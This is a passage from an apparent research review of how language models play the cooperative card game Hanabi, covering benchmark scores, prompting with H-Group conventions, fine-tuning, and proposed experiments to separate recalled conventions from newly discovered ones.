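The best reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, averaged about 15 to 18 points. With the Sherlock prompt, Grok-3-mini led with 18.0 points in three-player games and 17.4 in four-player games. Non-reasoning models generally scored below 10. The strongest models played about as well as the lowest quarter of human teams in 80,699 games logged on the website BoardGameGeek.

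Although these scores count the cards played before a loss, they are below the 20.92 points that first-level OBL agents average in two-player games without conventions, so they give no evidence that the models used conventions. The models lost some points because they failed to keep track of literal information. On average, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower with Mycroft than with Sherlock, and o4-mini scored about 3.7 points lower.

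Mixing models within a team did little harm to scores. With Mycroft, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. The two models may have learned similar habits from similar text, or they may have relied very little on conventions. The low scores make the second explanation plausible.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what the newest models can do in Hanabi. The Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol results above come only from Cat and Dog.

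### Putting the H-Group's rules in the prompt

Dizdarević and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 with their stand-ins for human players, which follow H-Group conventions. One prompt described only the game. The other also encoded the conventions explicitly, in several pages of H-Group rules covering which card a hint is about, when a hint means "play" or "save", and how a finesse works.

| DeepSeek-R1 with the stand-ins | Two players, mean (median) | Three players, mean (median) |
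|---|---|---|
| Game rules only | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| With H-Group rules | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |

Each average comes from only 100 games. The two-player gain of 4.48 points is still unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error can be at most about 1.6, but the three-player gain could easily be. Even with the H-Group rules, DeepSeek-R1 scored zero in at least half of its two-player games, and its average was far below OBL's 21.04 with the same partners.

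The three-player result may mean that DeepSeek-R1 already knew the conventions, or that it could not apply them. If it already knew them, the two-player gain is harder to explain. In the three-player test, both versions of DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than every agent trained without the full set of human games.

The published three-player prompt also swaps the numbers of hint tokens and lives, giving the team three hint tokens and eight lives, although it later includes the correct rule that losing three lives ends the game. If the researchers used this text, it could have encouraged reckless play with either prompt. DeepSeek-R1 also received only the current position and its partners' latest actions, so it had little chance to learn a partner's habits during a game.

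In Softmax's *Hanabi*, an online league, people compete by writing prompts. Each prompt can state conventions, and Claude follows it while playing one seat in a four-player game. Because the same model can play every seat, researchers could run a controlled experiment by giving the players matching conventions in some games and conflicting ones in others. Any difference in score would then come from the instructions rather than the players' skill.

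### Fine-tuning on Hanabi

Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on records of Hanabi play by o3 and Grok-3-mini. The small model then began to give early hints about 1s and play those cards, which it had rarely done before. The habit is useful, but the model learned it by imitation, and players need little or no convention to understand the hint.

Reinforcement learning then raised the small model's average by 7.5 points with the Sherlock prompt, to about 12. The reward came from a language model's ratings of possible moves, not from the game's score. Any conventions the small model acquired could therefore reflect the kinds of moves the other model already rated highly. Training on the score alone would be a better test, though the starting model might already have learned published conventions.

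Another approach combines a stated convention with training on the game. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) used a language model, given a written instruction, to guide the training of a separate Hanabi agent. Two instructions produced two different strategies. The agents still had to learn to play well, but a person chose their strategy by writing the instruction.

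### Separating recall from discovery

The clearest sign of recall comes from Hayler and colleagues' experiments with a smaller version of Hanabi, with three colours, three ranks and one life. Text agents often failed because the player receiving a hint assumed that the team would eventually play every hinted card, while the player giving the hint did not follow that rule. The researchers identify this assumption as the Good Touch Principle, part of the H-Group's system. The receiver may have recalled the principle, but could also have reasoned that nobody would waste a hint on a useless card.

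Reversing the ranks would help to distinguish discovering a convention from repeating one. The team would build each stack from 5 down to 1, and each colour would have three 5s and only one 1. A policy trained from scratch would do just as well, because only the names have changed. A model that repeated "save the 5s" would protect the most common cards instead of the 1s, which can't be replaced. But a capable model might adapt the known convention to the new ranks, so success would not prove discovery.

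A newly invented game would provide stronger evidence, especially if the software scrambled the signals for each team. The permuted-signals game already does this on a small scale, and its software allows more levers and signals. Researchers could test for interrelated conventions by giving Alice fewer signals than there are levers, so that players would have to combine signals across turns. Separate teams should then arrive at different but equally good codes.

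Neither Ramesh et al. nor Dizdarević et al. ran this kind of test on full Hanabi. However, Ramesh et al. released records of 1,520 games, which researchers could use to measure the convention gap. If they found a gap, they could check whether the pattern matched the H-Group's rules or a different system, and then whether it persisted in the reversed game.
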